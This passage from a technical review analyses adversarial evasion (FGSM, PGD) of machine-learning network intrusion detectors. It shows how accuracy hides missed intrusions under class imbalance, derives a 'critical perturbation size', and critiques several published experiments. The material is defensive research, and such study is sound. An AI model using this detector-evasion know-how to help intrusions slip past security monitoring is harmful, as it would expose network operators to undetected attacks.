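Papadopoulos and colleagues conclude that neural networks are more robust to FGSM on Bot-IoT than on NSL-KDD, where an earlier experiment had succeeded with ε = 0.02. But the smallest perturbation they tested was 0.1, which already sharply lowered the five-class detector's scores under the untargeted form. They did not test whether 0.02 would also lower them. The two experiments also differ in their features and class mix, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the dataset.

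### What accuracy hides when benign traffic is rare

Almost all Bot-IoT records are attacks, whereas company traffic is mostly benign. A rule that labels every record an intrusion has 99.985% accuracy, 99.985% precision and 100% recall on Bot-IoT. Its accuracy is higher than the trained binary detector's 99.6% on clean records. But the rule would be useless on a real network because every benign connection would set off an alarm.

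For the binary detector, accuracy is therefore almost the same as intrusion recall, and it hides false alarms. Mislabelling all 107 benign records would lower accuracy by 0.015 percentage points, and missing all 14 thefts would lower it by 0.002. If a perturbation did both, the three-decimal accuracy in the table would either stay the same or fall by 0.001.

The 5% sample makes this worse than it had to be. The full dataset has 9,543 benign records and 1,587 theft records, few enough to keep them all. Sampling every class at the same rate left 477 benign records and 79 theft records, and the split into training and test sets reduced these further.

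The five-class accuracies also mostly measure recall on floods. Accuracy after the untargeted perturbation was 14.1%, so recall on the two flood classes combined must be between 11.9% (if the detector labelled every benign, reconnaissance and theft record correctly) and 14.5% (if it labelled them all incorrectly). For the targeted form, the range is 40.6% to 43.2%.

The number of intrusions that went undetected is much less certain. Papadopoulos and colleagues point out that an intrusion classified as the wrong type still raises an alert, although it makes more work for analysts. A detector that labelled every distributed flood an ordinary flood, and the reverse, could have an accuracy of 2.5% without missing any intrusions. An accuracy of 14.1% is consistent with flagging anywhere from about 14% to 100% of intrusions as some type of intrusion. The reported recall of 0.249 doesn't narrow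 this range, because it could be a pooled score or an average over the five classes.

The researchers' description of the confusion matrices suggests that many floods did go undetected. They write that the detector labelled a large portion of the flood traffic and a small part of the reconnaissance benign, while its results on theft stayed about the same. They conclude that an intruder could launch floods more successfully but that data theft would still be detected. The conclusion about theft rests on 14 records. Even if the detector caught all of them, its true recall could be as low as 77%, by the interval given earlier. The researchers also found that the perturbed detector mislabelled more records as theft. If it did so for 1% of the floods, an analyst would have to search more than 7,000 false theft alerts for the 14 real ones.

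## Multi-class detectors, class by class

A multi-class detector that mislabels an intrusion still raises an alarm if the wrong label is another type of intrusion, but not if it is benign. This invented confusion matrix for 1,000 records separates the two errors:

| True class | Labelled benign | Labelled flood | Labelled scan | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | 792 | 5 | 3 | 800 |
| Flood | 15 | 90 | 45 | 150 |
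| Scan | 30 | 5 | 15 | 50 |

Recall on floods is 90 / 150 = 60%. The detector labels another 45 floods as scans, which still raises an alarm, so any-intrusion recall on floods is 135 / 150 = 90%. On scans, recall is 30% and any-intrusion recall is 40%, because most of the mislabelled scans are labelled benign. Over both classes, the detector names 52.5% of intrusions correctly and flags 77.5%.

A wrong name still costs something. Blocking one address stops a flood from a single machine but does little against a distributed one.

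Even without any perturbation, detectors label some attacks benign and assign others to the wrong attack class. *Cross-Layer Intrusion Detection in 5G O-RAN* (2026) reports both errors for a detector that classifies ten-second windows of mobile network traffic using XGBoost, a method that adds up the outputs of many small decision trees. The detector labels 37.3% of denial-of-service windows benign and 18.3% distributed denial of service, so recall on denial of service is at most 44.4%, while any-intrusion recall is 62.7%. For distributed denial of service, the corresponding figures are 64.7% and 77.1%. Intrusions labelled benign make up 52.9% of all the detector's errors.

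### What accuracy leaves open

Many multi-class tests of FGSM give only overall scores for the perturbed records. Those scores still limit how many intrusions the detector can have missed, as they did for Bot-IoT. If the accuracy is a and the benign share of the test set is b, the share of intrusions with the right name lies between

(a − b) / (1 − b) and a / (1 − b)

with values below 0 or above 1 cut off. Any-intrusion recall has the same lower limit, but it can be as high as 100%.

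Nguyen, Tran and Nguyen (2025) report in *Adversarial Attack and Defense in AI-Powered Intrusion Detection* that FGSM reduced the accuracy of a twelve-class system on CSE-CIC-IDS2018 from 99.7% to 1.14%. The system combines five models by weighted vote, but they applied FGSM only to the neural network, which has a tenth of the vote. The 1.14% is therefore probably the accuracy of that network, not of the whole system.

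An accuracy of 1.14% on their 42,634 test records means 486 correct labels. At least 5,514 of the 6,000 benign records must therefore have set off false alarms, and at most 1.3% of the intrusions were assigned the correct class. But the detector could have flagged all 36,634 intrusions under the wrong attack class and still had the same accuracy. A rule that always answers "benign" would have an accuracy of 14.1% and detect no intrusions.

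That 14.1% is low because Nguyen and colleagues capped every class at 6,000 test records. In the original data they list, 73% of records are benign, so the same rule would score 73%. The cap brings the common classes closer in size but doesn't add records to the rare ones. SQL injection has 16 test records, and the next two smallest web intrusions have 29 and 78. Together the three are 0.3% of the test set.

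For its undefended detector, *Enhancing IoT Intrusion Detection Systems through Adversarial Training* (Gurung, Ghimire and Amsaad, 2025) reports recall by class on clean records but not on perturbed ones. The detector is a ten-class XGBoost model, tested on 3.9 million flow records from NF-ToN-IoT-v2, a dataset of traffic from internet-connected devices. On clean records, accuracy was 95.4%. Recall was at least 92% on eight classes, 73% on injection and 30% on man-in-the-middle intrusions, in which the intruder secretly relays traffic between two parties. The man-in-the-middle errors lowered accuracy by only 0.04 points because the class has just 2,317 records.

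FGSM reduced accuracy to 39.4%. Since 27.4% of the records were benign, the detector could have classified between 17% and 54% of intrusions correctly, and flagged between 17% and 100% of them as attacks of any kind. The perturbation is also unclear, because XGBoost has no gradient for FGSM to use and the method section specifies neither a substitute network nor a value for ε.

Even a figure called an evasion rate may not count evasions in the sense that matters to an intruder. Maseno, Sun and Wang (2026), in *Detecting adversarial evasion in deep learning intrusion detection systems using explainable AI*, compared an LSTM with a GRU, a simpler network of the same family, on ten traffic classes:

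| | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under FGSM | Fall as a share of clean accuracy | Reported evasion rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 96.1% | 60.9% | 36.6% | 37.4% |
| GRU | 96.2% | 51.3% | 46.6% | 47.0% |

The third column is calculated from the networks' accuracies. The evasion rates are so close to it that they probably count every record whose label changed from right to wrong, including benign records flagged as intrusions and intrusions assigned to the wrong attack class. The two networks' accuracies differed by no more than 0.01 points on clean records but by almost ten points under FGSM, so clean accuracy did not predict the difference.

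### When accuracy and detection disagree

Coutinho and colleagues also tested multi-class versions of their memory-table detectors and published the share of intrusions labelled benign. The "Bloom" variant uses more compact memory. As in their binary tests, the perturbed figures are averages of results under FGSM, computed on a stand-in network, and under two kinds of random noise. The clean accuracy is the perturbed accuracy plus the published drop.

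| Dataset | Detector | Clean accuracy | Perturbed accuracy | Intrusions labelled benign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bot-IoT | Standard | 87.3% | 32.3% | 1.9% |
| Bot-IoT | Bloom | 80.5% | 39.6% | 1.0% |
| CICIDS | Standard | 93.4% | 77.8% | 87.0% |
| CICIDS | Bloom | 59.5% | 77.3% | 87.6% |
| UNSW-NB15 | Standard | 68.8% | 14.3% | 11.6% |
| UNSW-NB15 | Bloom | 48.4% | 15.7% | 11.0% |

On CICIDS, only about one intrusion in eight raises an alarm, although the detectors' accuracy makes them seem trustworthy. On Bot-IoT, the standard detector's accuracy is less than half as high, but 98% of intrusions still raise an alarm. Almost every Bot-IoT record is an intrusion, so about 66% of all records must have been labeled as the wrong type of intrusion.

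The Bloom detector's accuracy on CICIDS rose by almost 18 points under attack. This can happen when a perturbation turns false alarms into correct benign labels faster than it hides intrusions, and benign traffic is common enough to dominate the average.

Coutinho and colleagues also report miss rates by attack type. On CICIDS, the standard detector labelled 84% to 91% of each type as benign, with denial of service at the low end and botnet traffic and web intrusions at the high end. On Bot-IoT, the miss rates were 4% for reconnaissance, 2% for both kinds of flood and zero for theft. On UNSW-NB15, another benchmark of company-style traffic, they ranged from 7% to 18%, and the rarer types weren't consistently missed more often. Shellcode, one of the rarest, had a miss rate of 9%, half that of denial of service.

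As in the binary tests, these rates include misses on clean records. A detector that raises alarms indiscriminately can also have a low rate. Averaged over all three datasets and both the binary and multi-class tasks, the perturbed detectors flagged between 51% and 61% of benign records. Under FGSM, their Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect labels and 0 for guessing, was slightly below zero. The 98% on Bot-IoT may therefore reflect little ability to recognise intrusions.

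On Bot-IoT, the binary detectors passed more intrusions as benign than the multi-class ones did, 6.6% against 1.9% for the standard design and 18.7% against 1.0% for Bloom. The same holds on UNSW-NB15, but not on CICIDS. An untargeted perturbation would likely produce such a gap, because a multi-class detector has wrong labels other than benign. But a higher false alarm rate in the multi-class versions could also produce it, and an intruder could use the targeted form of the attack, which pushes traffic toward the benign label specifically. Papadopoulos and colleagues did report that their perturbed five-class detector labelled many Bot-IoT floods benign.

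### Twelve classes of device traffic

Raj and colleagues set out to compare how well different intrusion types survive perturbation. They used ACI-IoT-2023, a dataset of traffic from internet-connected devices, with benign traffic and eleven types of intrusion. These are the test records and the clean F1 scores, in percent, for their three models:

| Class | Category | Records | "CNN" | LSTM | Random forest |
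|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARP spoofing | Spoofing | 1 | 4.1 | 9.5 | 0.0 |
| UDP flood | Denial of service | 142 | 34.3 | 51.8 | 96.7 |
| Vulnerability scan | Reconnaissance | 4,616 | 98.5 | 99.4 | 99.9 |
| OS scan | Reconnaissance | 4,753 | 98.1 | 99.0 | 100.0 |
| Dictionary attack | Brute force | 7,418 | 99.3 | 99.5 | 100.0 |
| Ping sweep | Reconnaissance | 9,196 | 96.5 | 96.8 | 100.0 |
| Slowloris | Denial of service | 10,393 | 99.9 | 99.9 | 100.0 |
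| DNS flood | Denial of service | 10,616 | 99.5 | 99.6 | 100.0 |
| SYN flood | Denial of service | 13,583 | 99.9 | 99.9 | 99.9 |
| ICMP flood | Denial of service | 30,996 | 99.9 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Benign | Benign | 66,299 | 98.5 | 98.9 | 100.0 |
| Port scan | Reconnaissance | 88,270 | 99.9 | 99.9 | 100.0 |

Another table in the paper lists 6,380 dictionary attacks in the entire dataset, which can't be right if the test set, a fifth of the data, has 7,418. The counts in the paper's text do agree with the test set.

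The "CNN" has no convolutions. By the paper's own equations, it is a stack of six fully connected layers with 256 units each. FGSM affected it and the LSTM as follows, where the lower limits on any-intrusion recall come from the formula above:

| ε | Fully connected: accuracy | Any-intrusion recall at least | LSTM: accuracy | Any-intrusion recall at least |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.1% | 98.7% | 99.4% | 99.1% |
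| 0.01 | 95.5% | 93.8% | 85.0% | 79.5% |
| 0.05 | 56.1% | 39.9% | 58.3% | 42.9% |
| 0.1 | 49.5% | 30.9% | 51.3% | 33.4% |

At ε = 0.01, both networks still flag most intrusions, regardless of whether they name the attack class correctly. At ε = 0.1, the accuracies are consistent with the networks flagging anywhere from a third of intrusions to all of them. PGD at the same ε reduced the accuracies further, to 28.7% and 29.6%.

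Raj and colleagues describe the results for the perturbed classes in charts and text, but give no table of scores. They write that benign traffic was affected most in both networks, with F1 falling to around 0.2 at ε = 0.1. Scores for reconnaissance and denial of service fell moderately, and those for brute force stayed relatively stable.

Much of the fully connected network's poor benign result must come from false alarms rather than missed intrusions. If its benign F1 was exactly 0.2, its accuracy of 49.5% puts benign recall between 11% and 23%. The lower figure applies if every record the network labelled benign really was benign, and the higher one if it labelled every misclassified intrusion as benign. In either case, it flagged more than 50,000 benign records as intrusions. Any-intrusion recall could be anywhere from 59% to 100%.

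Those extra false alarms appear only because Raj and colleagues perturbed the benign records too. If they had perturbed only the intrusions, the categories might have ranked quite differently.

Their figures for reconnaissance are hard to reconcile. They describe a "moderate" fall, but also report that reconnaissance lost up to 78% of its F1, compared with 0.04% for brute force. The 78% can't be the loss for reconnaissance as a whole in either neural network under FGSM. Even if all the denial-of-service and brute-force classes had kept perfect scores at ε = 0.1, and benign F1 was 0.2, the networks' weighted F1 scores would require an average of at least 30% on the reconnaissance classes, which is a fall of at most about 70%. The 78% may come from a single type of scan, from PGD or from the random forest.

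A fall in a category's score may also come partly from confusion between its own classes. Reconnaissance has four classes, and an analyst who sees a port scan labelled as an OS scan still learns that someone is probing the network. Brute force has only one class, so its score can't fall this way. If the F1 on dictionary attacks did stay at 99%, recall on them was at least 98%, which would be good evidence that some intrusions remain detectable while overall accuracy halves.

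### Did the rare classes become undetectable?

Raj and colleagues conclude that ARP spoofing and UDP floods, their two rarest classes, were poorly detected on clean data and became "completely undetectable" under perturbation. They present this as evidence that class imbalance makes detectors more vulnerable.

The conclusion about ARP spoofing rests on the single test record discussed earlier. At most, each neural network went from detecting that record to missing it.

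The 142 UDP flood records are enough to measure recall reasonably well, but F1 doesn't measure it. The LSTM's clean F1 of 51.8% is consistent with any recall from 35% to 100%. Full recall is quite plausible because Raj and colleagues weighted each class inversely to its size in training. A UDP flood counted about 620 times as much as a port scan, before they also resampled the smaller classes. Such weights make a network more likely to use the rare label, so it catches most of the rare records but also mislabels others as rare. The fully connected network could have caught all 142 floods and still had an F1 of 34.3% if it also labeled 544 other records as UDP floods.

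Perturbation makes the same ambiguity worse. If a network still catches every UDP flood but also applies that label to 5% of all other records, its F1 on the class falls to 2.3%. That would look like zero on a chart, but only an F1 of exactly zero would prove that the network missed every flood. This scenario is plausible for the fully connected network, which assigned about 124,000 wrong labels at ε = 0.1.

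The wider claim about class size doesn't fit the category results either. Dictionary attacks, the fifth-smallest of the twelve classes, held up best, while benign traffic, the second-largest, fell furthest by the paper's account. The rare classes may well have lost their recall, but confirming that would require the confusion matrices for the perturbed traffic.

### What the three models were

Raj and colleagues recommend CNN-based detectors for hostile environments, but their "CNN" is fully connected, so the experiment provides no evidence about convolutional networks. The model is 10.5 points more accurate than the LSTM at a perturbation size of ε = 0.01, but about two points less accurate at 0.05 and 0.1. A two-point difference between single training runs means very little, given how widely Zaro's results varied from run to run.

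An LSTM normally carries a memory from each step of a sequence to the next, and its "forget gate" controls how much of the old memory to keep. Raj and colleagues gave theirs each flow record as a sequence of one step. The memory normally starts at zero, so the forget gate has nothing to scale down and no effect. It therefore couldn't help the network discard perturbations as noise, which Raj and colleagues suggested it might do.

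To support their claim that reconnaissance is fragile in every kind of model, they cite a robustness score called CLEVER, which was below 1.5 for scans and above 8 for brute force. The original CLEVER method estimates the smallest perturbation that would change a particular model's prediction. The formula in their paper instead averages the distances between pairs of test records in the same class. The formula doesn't use a model, so it gives identical scores for all three models. It measures how varied the records of a class are, not how close they lie to a given model's decision boundary.

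Another problem is that the 30 input features include the flow's start time and the flow ID, which usually combines a connection's addresses, ports and protocol. In a dataset of staged intrusions, a model can use these to learn when and between which machines each intrusion took place. This may partly explain the near-perfect clean scores. The perturbation also shifts the start time. If the start times have a standard deviation of one day, ε = 0.01 moves a flow by about 14 minutes, and ε = 0.1 moves it by almost two and a half hours. Either shift could move the flow from one staged intrusion's time slot into another's.

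This matters most for the random forest, whose accuracy had already collapsed at ε = 0.01 and barely changed at larger values. Raj and colleagues attribute the collapse to the way each branch of a decision tree compares one feature with a fixed threshold, which lets a tiny change send a record down a different path. They conclude that the model with the best accuracy on clean data can be the most brittle under attack.

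The forest received records perturbed for the fully connected network, so the test can't rank the three designs by how each responds to perturbations made for it. Perturbations made for another model are usually weaker, which makes the collapse more surprising.

Zaro found no such collapse. It also tested a random forest on FGSM records computed on a stand-in network, and the forest's recall rounded to 100.0% at every ε up to 0.5. An XGBoost model kept 99.9%. Zaro then ran an exact search for any allowed change that would hide an intrusion, on a sample of up to 200 flows per intrusion family. At ε = 0.2, at least 99.8% of the sampled intrusions could not be hidden from the forest by any allowed change. Decision-tree thresholds alone evidently do not make a detector brittle.

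The two experiments differ in several ways that could explain the contrast. Zaro removed flow IDs, addresses, ports and start times before training, and let the perturbation change only about half of the remaining features. Zaro's detectors were also binary, and the data came from a different network. Zaro suspects that many of the forest's branches use features the attacker wasn't allowed to change, such as the victim's replies, but didn't check this. Retraining Raj and colleagues' forest without the flow ID and start time would be a simple way to find out how much of its collapse came from those two columns.

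## How perturbation size decides which records are missed

### What ε = 0.1 means

Raj and colleagues' random forest collapsed at ε = 0.01, while Zaro's kept almost all its recall at ε = 0.5. These two values can't be compared without knowing the scaling, which determines how big a change in traffic each unit of ε represents.

Take an invented feature, the number of forward packets, with a minimum of 0, a maximum of 1,000 and a standard deviation of 30. To convert ε back into packets, multiply it by the range under 0-to-1 scaling, by half the range under −1-to-1 scaling, or by the standard deviation under standardisation. For a flow with 14 forward packets, ε = 0.1 allows these increases:

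| Scaling | Largest change | New packet count |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 10% of the range, or 100 packets | 114 |
| −1 to 1 | 5% of the range, or 50 packets | 64 |
| Standardised | A tenth of a standard deviation, or 3 packets | 17 |

An experimenter who wanted the same three-packet change under all three scalings would have to set ε to 0.003, 0.006 and 0.1.

No single conversion factor works for every feature in a flow record. Suppose another feature is a yes-or-no flag that is "yes" in half of all flows. Its range is 1 and its standard deviation is 0.5, so a standardised ε of 0.1 is 5% of the flag's range but only 0.3% of the packet count's. If two papers scale their features differently, the relative sizes of their perturbations therefore differ from feature to feature, and no adjustment to ε makes them equivalent.

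A standard deviation can't exceed half the range of the data, so a standardised ε of 0.1 is at most 5% of a feature's range. Raj and colleagues standardised their features but describe their three perturbation sizes as 1%, 5% and 10%. As percentages of a feature's range, the sizes are at most half of those figures, and far smaller for features with a few extreme values. On Zaro's logarithmic scale, steps multiply instead of adding, so the typical factor of 1.4 at ε = 0.1 grows to more than 5 at ε = 0.5.

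Papadopoulos and colleagues chose values of ε up to 1 partly because Bot-IoT has more records than NSL-KDD, where an earlier experiment used 0.02. But the number of records in a dataset doesn't determine how large a change it takes to flip the classification of any one record. If the earlier experiment scaled its features from 0 to 1, its 0.02 would equal 0.04 on the scale Papadopoulos and colleagues used, which is twice as wide.

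### The critical size of a record

Let z be a binary detector's raw output, measured from the alarm threshold, so that the detector raises an alarm when z is at least 0. For a detected intrusion, z is the margin. Let gᵢ be the rate at which z changes with feature i. If these rates stay constant over the step, FGSM lowers z by ε × (|g₁| + … + |gₙ|). The detector therefore misses the intrusion once ε exceeds

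ε* = z / (|g₁| + |g₂| + … + |gₙ|)

A record's critical size is its margin divided by the sum of the absolute gradients of the raw output. Using the gradients of the loss would give the wrong answer because they have an extra factor of p − 1.

For the intrusion in the three-feature example, the formula gives a critical size of 0.3 / 4 = 0.075, as before. Lowering the alarm threshold from 0.5 to 0.3 would add ln(0.7 / 0.3), or 0.85, to the margin and raise the critical size to 0.29. The detector would withstand a perturbation almost four times as large, but it would also raise more false alarms.

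In a linear detector, every record has the same gradients, so the detector loses intrusions in order of margin, smallest first. In a network with hidden layers, the gradients differ from record to record, so an intrusion with a larger margin can be missed before one with a smaller margin. For example, an intrusion with a margin of 2 and gradients adding up to 40 has a critical size of 0.05, while one with a margin of 1 and gradients adding up to 10 has a critical size of 0.1.

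The formula also helps explain a result in elShehaby and Matrawy's follow-up study. They gave their detectors between 12 and 123 features, starting with the most informative. For several configurations, the attack success rate fell as the number of features rose from 12 to 30, then climbed steeply. They suggest that with only 12 features, a successful attack has to change an important one, while a larger set lets the attacker spread small changes over many minor features. In the formula, each extra feature can increase the margin, the sum of gradients, or both. Going from 12 to 30 features raised F1 scores on clean records from 96–98% to at least 99.5%, so margins probably grew. Beyond 30, those scores had little room to improve, but FGSM could change every added feature.

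FGSM is designed for speed, not to find the critical size, the smallest change that works, as *Closeness and Uncertainty Aware Adversarial Examples Detection in Adversarial Machine Learning* (Tuna, Catak and Eskil, 2021) points out. The paper contrasts it with DeepFool, which treats the network as linear, calculates the smallest step to the nearest boundary, takes it, and repeats the calculation from the new position until the label changes. With a limit on the change to each feature, the calculation for a binary detector is the formula above.

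### Flat stretches and sudden drops

If each intrusion has a critical size, recall at ε is the share of intrusions whose critical size is larger than ε. Intrusions that the detector misses on clean data have a critical size of zero. *Adversarial Robustness Curves* (2019) proposed treating robustness as a function of ε. *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective* (Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert, 2020) describes the curve as the distribution of distances between records and the decision boundary.

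A table of recalls can therefore be turned into a rough distribution of critical sizes. For elShehaby and Matrawy's three-layer detector, subtracting neighbouring recalls gives:

| Critical size | Share of intrusions |
|---|---|
| Up to 0.04 | 0.1% |
| 0.04 to 0.06 | 4.3% |
| 0.06 to 0.08 | 52.5% |
| 0.08 to 0.1 | 14.6% |
| Above 0.1 | 28.5% |

Recall stays flat up to a perturbation size of 0.04 because almost no intrusion has a critical size that small. It then collapses because more than half of the intrusions have critical sizes between 0.06 and 0.08. The perturbation shrinks the margins from the start, but recall falls only when a margin reaches zero.

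Floods are one likely reason for such a cluster. A tool that opens thousands of near-identical connections produces thousands of near-identical records, with nearly the same margins and gradients. Without recall by intrusion type, elShehaby and Matrawy's figures can't confirm this, but an invented example shows the effect. Suppose the gradients add up to 40 for every record, and the average raw output is 4 for both floods and a more varied type of intrusion. The raw outputs follow a bell curve, with a standard deviation of 0.2 for the floods and 2 for the varied type. The average critical size is 0.1 in both classes, but recall falls very differently:

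| ε | Recall on floods | Recall on varied intrusions |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 98% |
| 0.05 | 100% | 84% |
| 0.09 | 98% | 58% |
| 0.11 | 2% | 42% |
| 0.15 | 0% | 16% |

The varied intrusions appear more fragile than the floods at ε = 0.05 but less fragile at ε = 0.15, so testing only one of these perturbation sizes would be misleading.

Rankings of whole models can reverse in the same way. Risse and colleagues compared networks on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten equally common classes. Of four networks hardened in some way, the one trained on perturbed images had the lowest error at ε = 1/255 (38%) and the highest at ε = 8/255 (92%). They also prove that, for any two non-overlapping sets of perturbation sizes, there are data and a pair of classifiers for which one classifier is better at every size in the first set and the other is better at every size in the second. Of the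 22 recent robustness papers they checked, 12 reported results at a single size.

Tests at widely spaced perturbation sizes can also miss the drop. In Papadopoulos and colleagues' untargeted test of their five-class detector, the scores fell sharply within the first step and changed little between ε = 0.1 and 1.

### Why several classes make it approximate

A multi-class detector has a separate margin against each wrong label, equal to the raw output for the correct label minus the raw output for the wrong one. Dividing that margin by the sum of the absolute values of its gradient gives the perturbation size that would produce the wrong label. The smallest of these sizes is the record's critical size, but untargeted FGSM may not find it because it follows a mixture of the directions toward all the wrong labels.

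The infiltration record from the earlier two-feature example shows how much an untargeted step can overestimate the critical size. The record's class probabilities give margins of ln(0.41 / 0.38) = 0.076 against benign and ln(0.41 / 0.21) = 0.669 against botnet. The absolute values of the margin gradients add up to 2 for benign and 4 for botnet, and dividing the margins by these sums gives critical sizes of 0.038 and 0.167. A step targeted at benign therefore hides the intrusion at any ε above 0.038. The untargeted step raises one feature and lowers the other, and their effects on the benign margin cancel exactly. The detector therefore keeps the right label until ε reaches 0.167, more than four times the true critical size, and then switches to botnet.

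The size of the raw outputs also affects FGSM and PGD, which use the output probabilities to weight the wrong labels. Multiplying all the outputs by the same positive number changes those probabilities, but it changes no label or critical size, because margins and gradients scale together. In *Adversarial Robustness under Long-Tailed Distribution*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2021) found that scaling an image classifier's outputs either up or down made it appear more robust to PGD. Scaling up made gradients vanish because of the rounding problem described earlier. Scaling down made the probabilities almost equal, so PGD pushed every image of a class toward the average of the wrong classes, regardless of which one was closest. The scaling did not affect AutoAttack, which combines several attacks.

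### When a larger step does less

Suppose a detector has one feature, labels values between 0.4 and 0.6 benign, and treats everything else as an intrusion. A network needs only two hidden units for this:

z = max(0, x − 0.5) + max(0, 0.5 − x) − 0.1

An intrusion at 0.35 has a margin of 0.05 and a gradient of −1, so its critical size is 0.05. FGSM raises the feature by the full ε:

| ε | New value | z predicted by the linear formula | Actual z | Result |
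|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | 0.39 | 0.01 | 0.01 | Detected |
| 0.1 | 0.45 | −0.05 | −0.05 | Missed |
| 0.2 | 0.55 | −0.15 | −0.05 | Missed |
| 0.3 | 0.65 | −0.25 | 0.05 | Detected |

The direction was right, but the largest step carried the record through the benign region and out the other side.

Overshooting can also change which intrusions get through without changing recall. If there is a second intrusion at 0.2, the detector misses the first and catches the second at ε = 0.1, and misses both at ε = 0.22. At ε = 0.3, it catches the first again but still misses the second, so recall returns to 50%, the same as at ε = 0.1.

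A real attacker doesn't have to use the largest change allowed. The first intrusion's critical size is still 0.05, and an attacker allowed a change of 0.3 could choose 0.1. Recall under FGSM at a single ε can therefore overstate how well a detector would do against an attacker who tries smaller steps. An experimenter can correct for this by also counting a record as missed at ε if any smaller step hides it. This takes little extra computation, because all the steps start from the same record and share one gradient calculation.

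Recall never rose from one value of ε to the next in elShehaby and Matrawy's five detectors, so any overshooting up to 0.1 was too rare to show in the totals. Overshooting may matter more at larger values. Bunzel and Siwakoti (2026), in *Detecting Adversarial Evasion Attacks Against Autoencoder-Based Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, found that FGSM was most effective at 0.5 and less effective above that.

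### Do rare classes fail at smaller ε?

By the formula, a class loses recall at smaller perturbations if its records have thin margins or steep gradients. Having few training records could plausibly cause thin margins. Training minimises the total loss, so where two classes overlap, the network reduces the loss more by classifying the common one correctly. In a well-calibrated network, this lowers the rare class's raw output, relative to the common one's, by the natural logarithm of the ratio between their sizes. For a ratio of 1,000 to 1, the reduction is 6.9. If the gradients add up to 100, each rare record's critical size is 0.069 smaller than it would be if the classes were the same size.

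Wu and colleagues tested the effect of class imbalance on image classifiers by training networks on a version of CIFAR-10 whose largest class had 50 times as many images as its smallest. They used adversarial training, in which the network learns from perturbed examples. Recall under PGD was lower for the rare classes than for the common ones. To separate imbalance from a shortage of data, they also trained on a balanced set with the same total number of images. This balanced set lowered recall across all classes compared with the full dataset, while the imbalanced set made the common classes more robust than they were with balanced data. They attribute the common classes' added robustness to the network's bias toward predicting common labels.

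Another of their results supports the idea that rare classes have thin margins. Correcting the raw outputs for class size after training raised accuracy on clean images from 62.3% to 74.3%, but raised accuracy under AutoAttack only from 28.2% to 30.5%. Most of the gain disappeared under attack, as would be expected if the correction had moved many images only slightly past the decision boundary.

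Later work supports this. *Long-tailed Adversarial Training with Self-Distillation* (2025) gives a theoretical argument that adversarial training harms rare classes more than ordinary training does. *TAET* (2025) finds that existing methods for making networks robust still do poorly on rare classes. It also notes that most work on robustness with imbalanced data reports ordinary accuracy, even though macro recall is common in other research on imbalance.

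All this evidence comes from images and mostly from adversarially trained networks, whereas the detectors in the previous sections had ordinary training. Wu and colleagues' ordinarily trained network fell from 77.2% accuracy on clean images to 0% under PGD at the same perturbation size, 8/255, so recall was zero for every class and could not be compared between them.

### Classes differ even when they are the same size

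Rarity can't be the only cause, because large differences between classes also appear when every class has the same number of examples. In *To be Robust or to be Fair*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2020) adversarially trained a network on CIFAR-10, which is balanced. The network recognised 93% of clean car images and 67% of perturbed ones. For cats, the figures were 65% and 17%. *GF-Score* (2026), which measures such differences without running an attack, lists training methods that researchers have since proposed to reduce them.

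Xu and colleagues report that ordinarily trained networks don't have this problem, but *Robustness May Be at Odds with Fairness* (Benz, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) found that their robustness also differs between classes. The two results may be compatible. Xu and colleagues' ordinary networks misclassified every image at 8/255, so their test couldn't have detected a difference in critical size. If cats failed at 1/255 and cars at 3/255, for example, both classes would have zero accuracy at 8/255.

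Benz and colleagues found that mostly the same classes were weak across different network designs, and that changing the training settings made little difference. They conclude that the cause lies in the data, and conjecture that a class is vulnerable when another class has very similar features, as cats and dogs do. The equivalent in network traffic would be an intrusion that resembles ordinary use. For example, a slow theft of files over a normal connection could have a thin margin even with a million training examples.

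Xu and colleagues also offer a theoretical explanation based on how spread out each class is. They consider a linear classifier and two equally common classes, one more scattered than the other. The scattered class has the higher error rate even without an attack. Adversarial training then moves the boundary toward that class, which reduces clean errors on the compact class and increases them on the scattered one. This conflicts with how Raj and colleagues interpret their "CLEVER" scores, since they assume that tightly clustered classes lie closer to a boundary and are easier to attack.

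### What the intrusion results add

In two of the intrusion experiments, classification seems to have worsened more for common classes than for rare ones, with floods affected more than theft in Papadopoulos and colleagues' five-class test, and benign traffic more than brute force in Raj and colleagues' neural networks.

Neither result shows that common classes fail at smaller ε. Papadopoulos and colleagues published confusion matrices only for clean records and for ε = 1, which can't distinguish a class that fails at 0.05 from one that fails at 0.9. The rise in false theft labels may also mean that large steps moved records into a region that the detector classifies as theft. If so, theft records could keep their label even if their original margins were very small.

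Raj and colleagues' result may partly reflect their class weights. Going by the original class proportions, training errors on dictionary attacks were weighted roughly nine times as heavily as errors on benign records, which tends to push the decision boundary toward the benign records. This would shrink benign margins and widen brute-force margins, reversing the usual effect of rarity. But port scans had an even lower weight than benign traffic, so by the same reasoning they should have been at least as vulnerable. The published category scores don't separate port scans from the other scans.

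Compensation doesn't always work, either. In Wu and colleagues' tests, showing the network rare images more often lowered accuracy from 62.3% to 58.6% on clean images and from 28.2% to 24.3% under AutoAttack. Weighting the loss instead raised accuracy by only 2.0 points on clean images and 0.9 points under AutoAttack. The gain from weighting looked like 5.2 points under PGD, so most of that apparent gain came from PGD failing to find changes that worked.

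Other intrusion results are mixed on whether rarity makes a class more vulnerable. Zaro's weakest families were among the smallest, but Coutinho and colleagues found no consistent pattern on UNSW-NB15. Scarce training data probably narrows a class's margins, but the class's resemblance to other traffic and the weights used in training could easily matter more.

### Rare and fragile are different properties

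Suppose every record of an intrusion type has a critical size of 0.05, and an attacker uses ε = 0.1. Recall on that type falls to zero no matter how many records it has, but the rarer the type, the less overall accuracy falls and the harder the loss is to notice.

A class that is rare in the test set is usually rare in the training set too, so the effects of the two are easy to confuse. Only the class's share of the training set can affect its margins, and only its share of the test set affects how visible a loss is in overall accuracy. NSL-KDD's remote-to-local intrusions are far more common in the test set than in the training set. If scarce training data makes that class fragile, much of the damage would show in overall accuracy on the standard test set.

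A direct test would be to train the same detector several times, each time with fewer examples of one intrusion type, and measure recall on the same test records at closely spaced values of ε. The traffic would stay the same, so any consistent shift in that type's critical sizes would come from the smaller number of training examples. Repeating each training run with different starting weights would show how much of the shift was chance.

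## Whether perturbed records could come from real traffic

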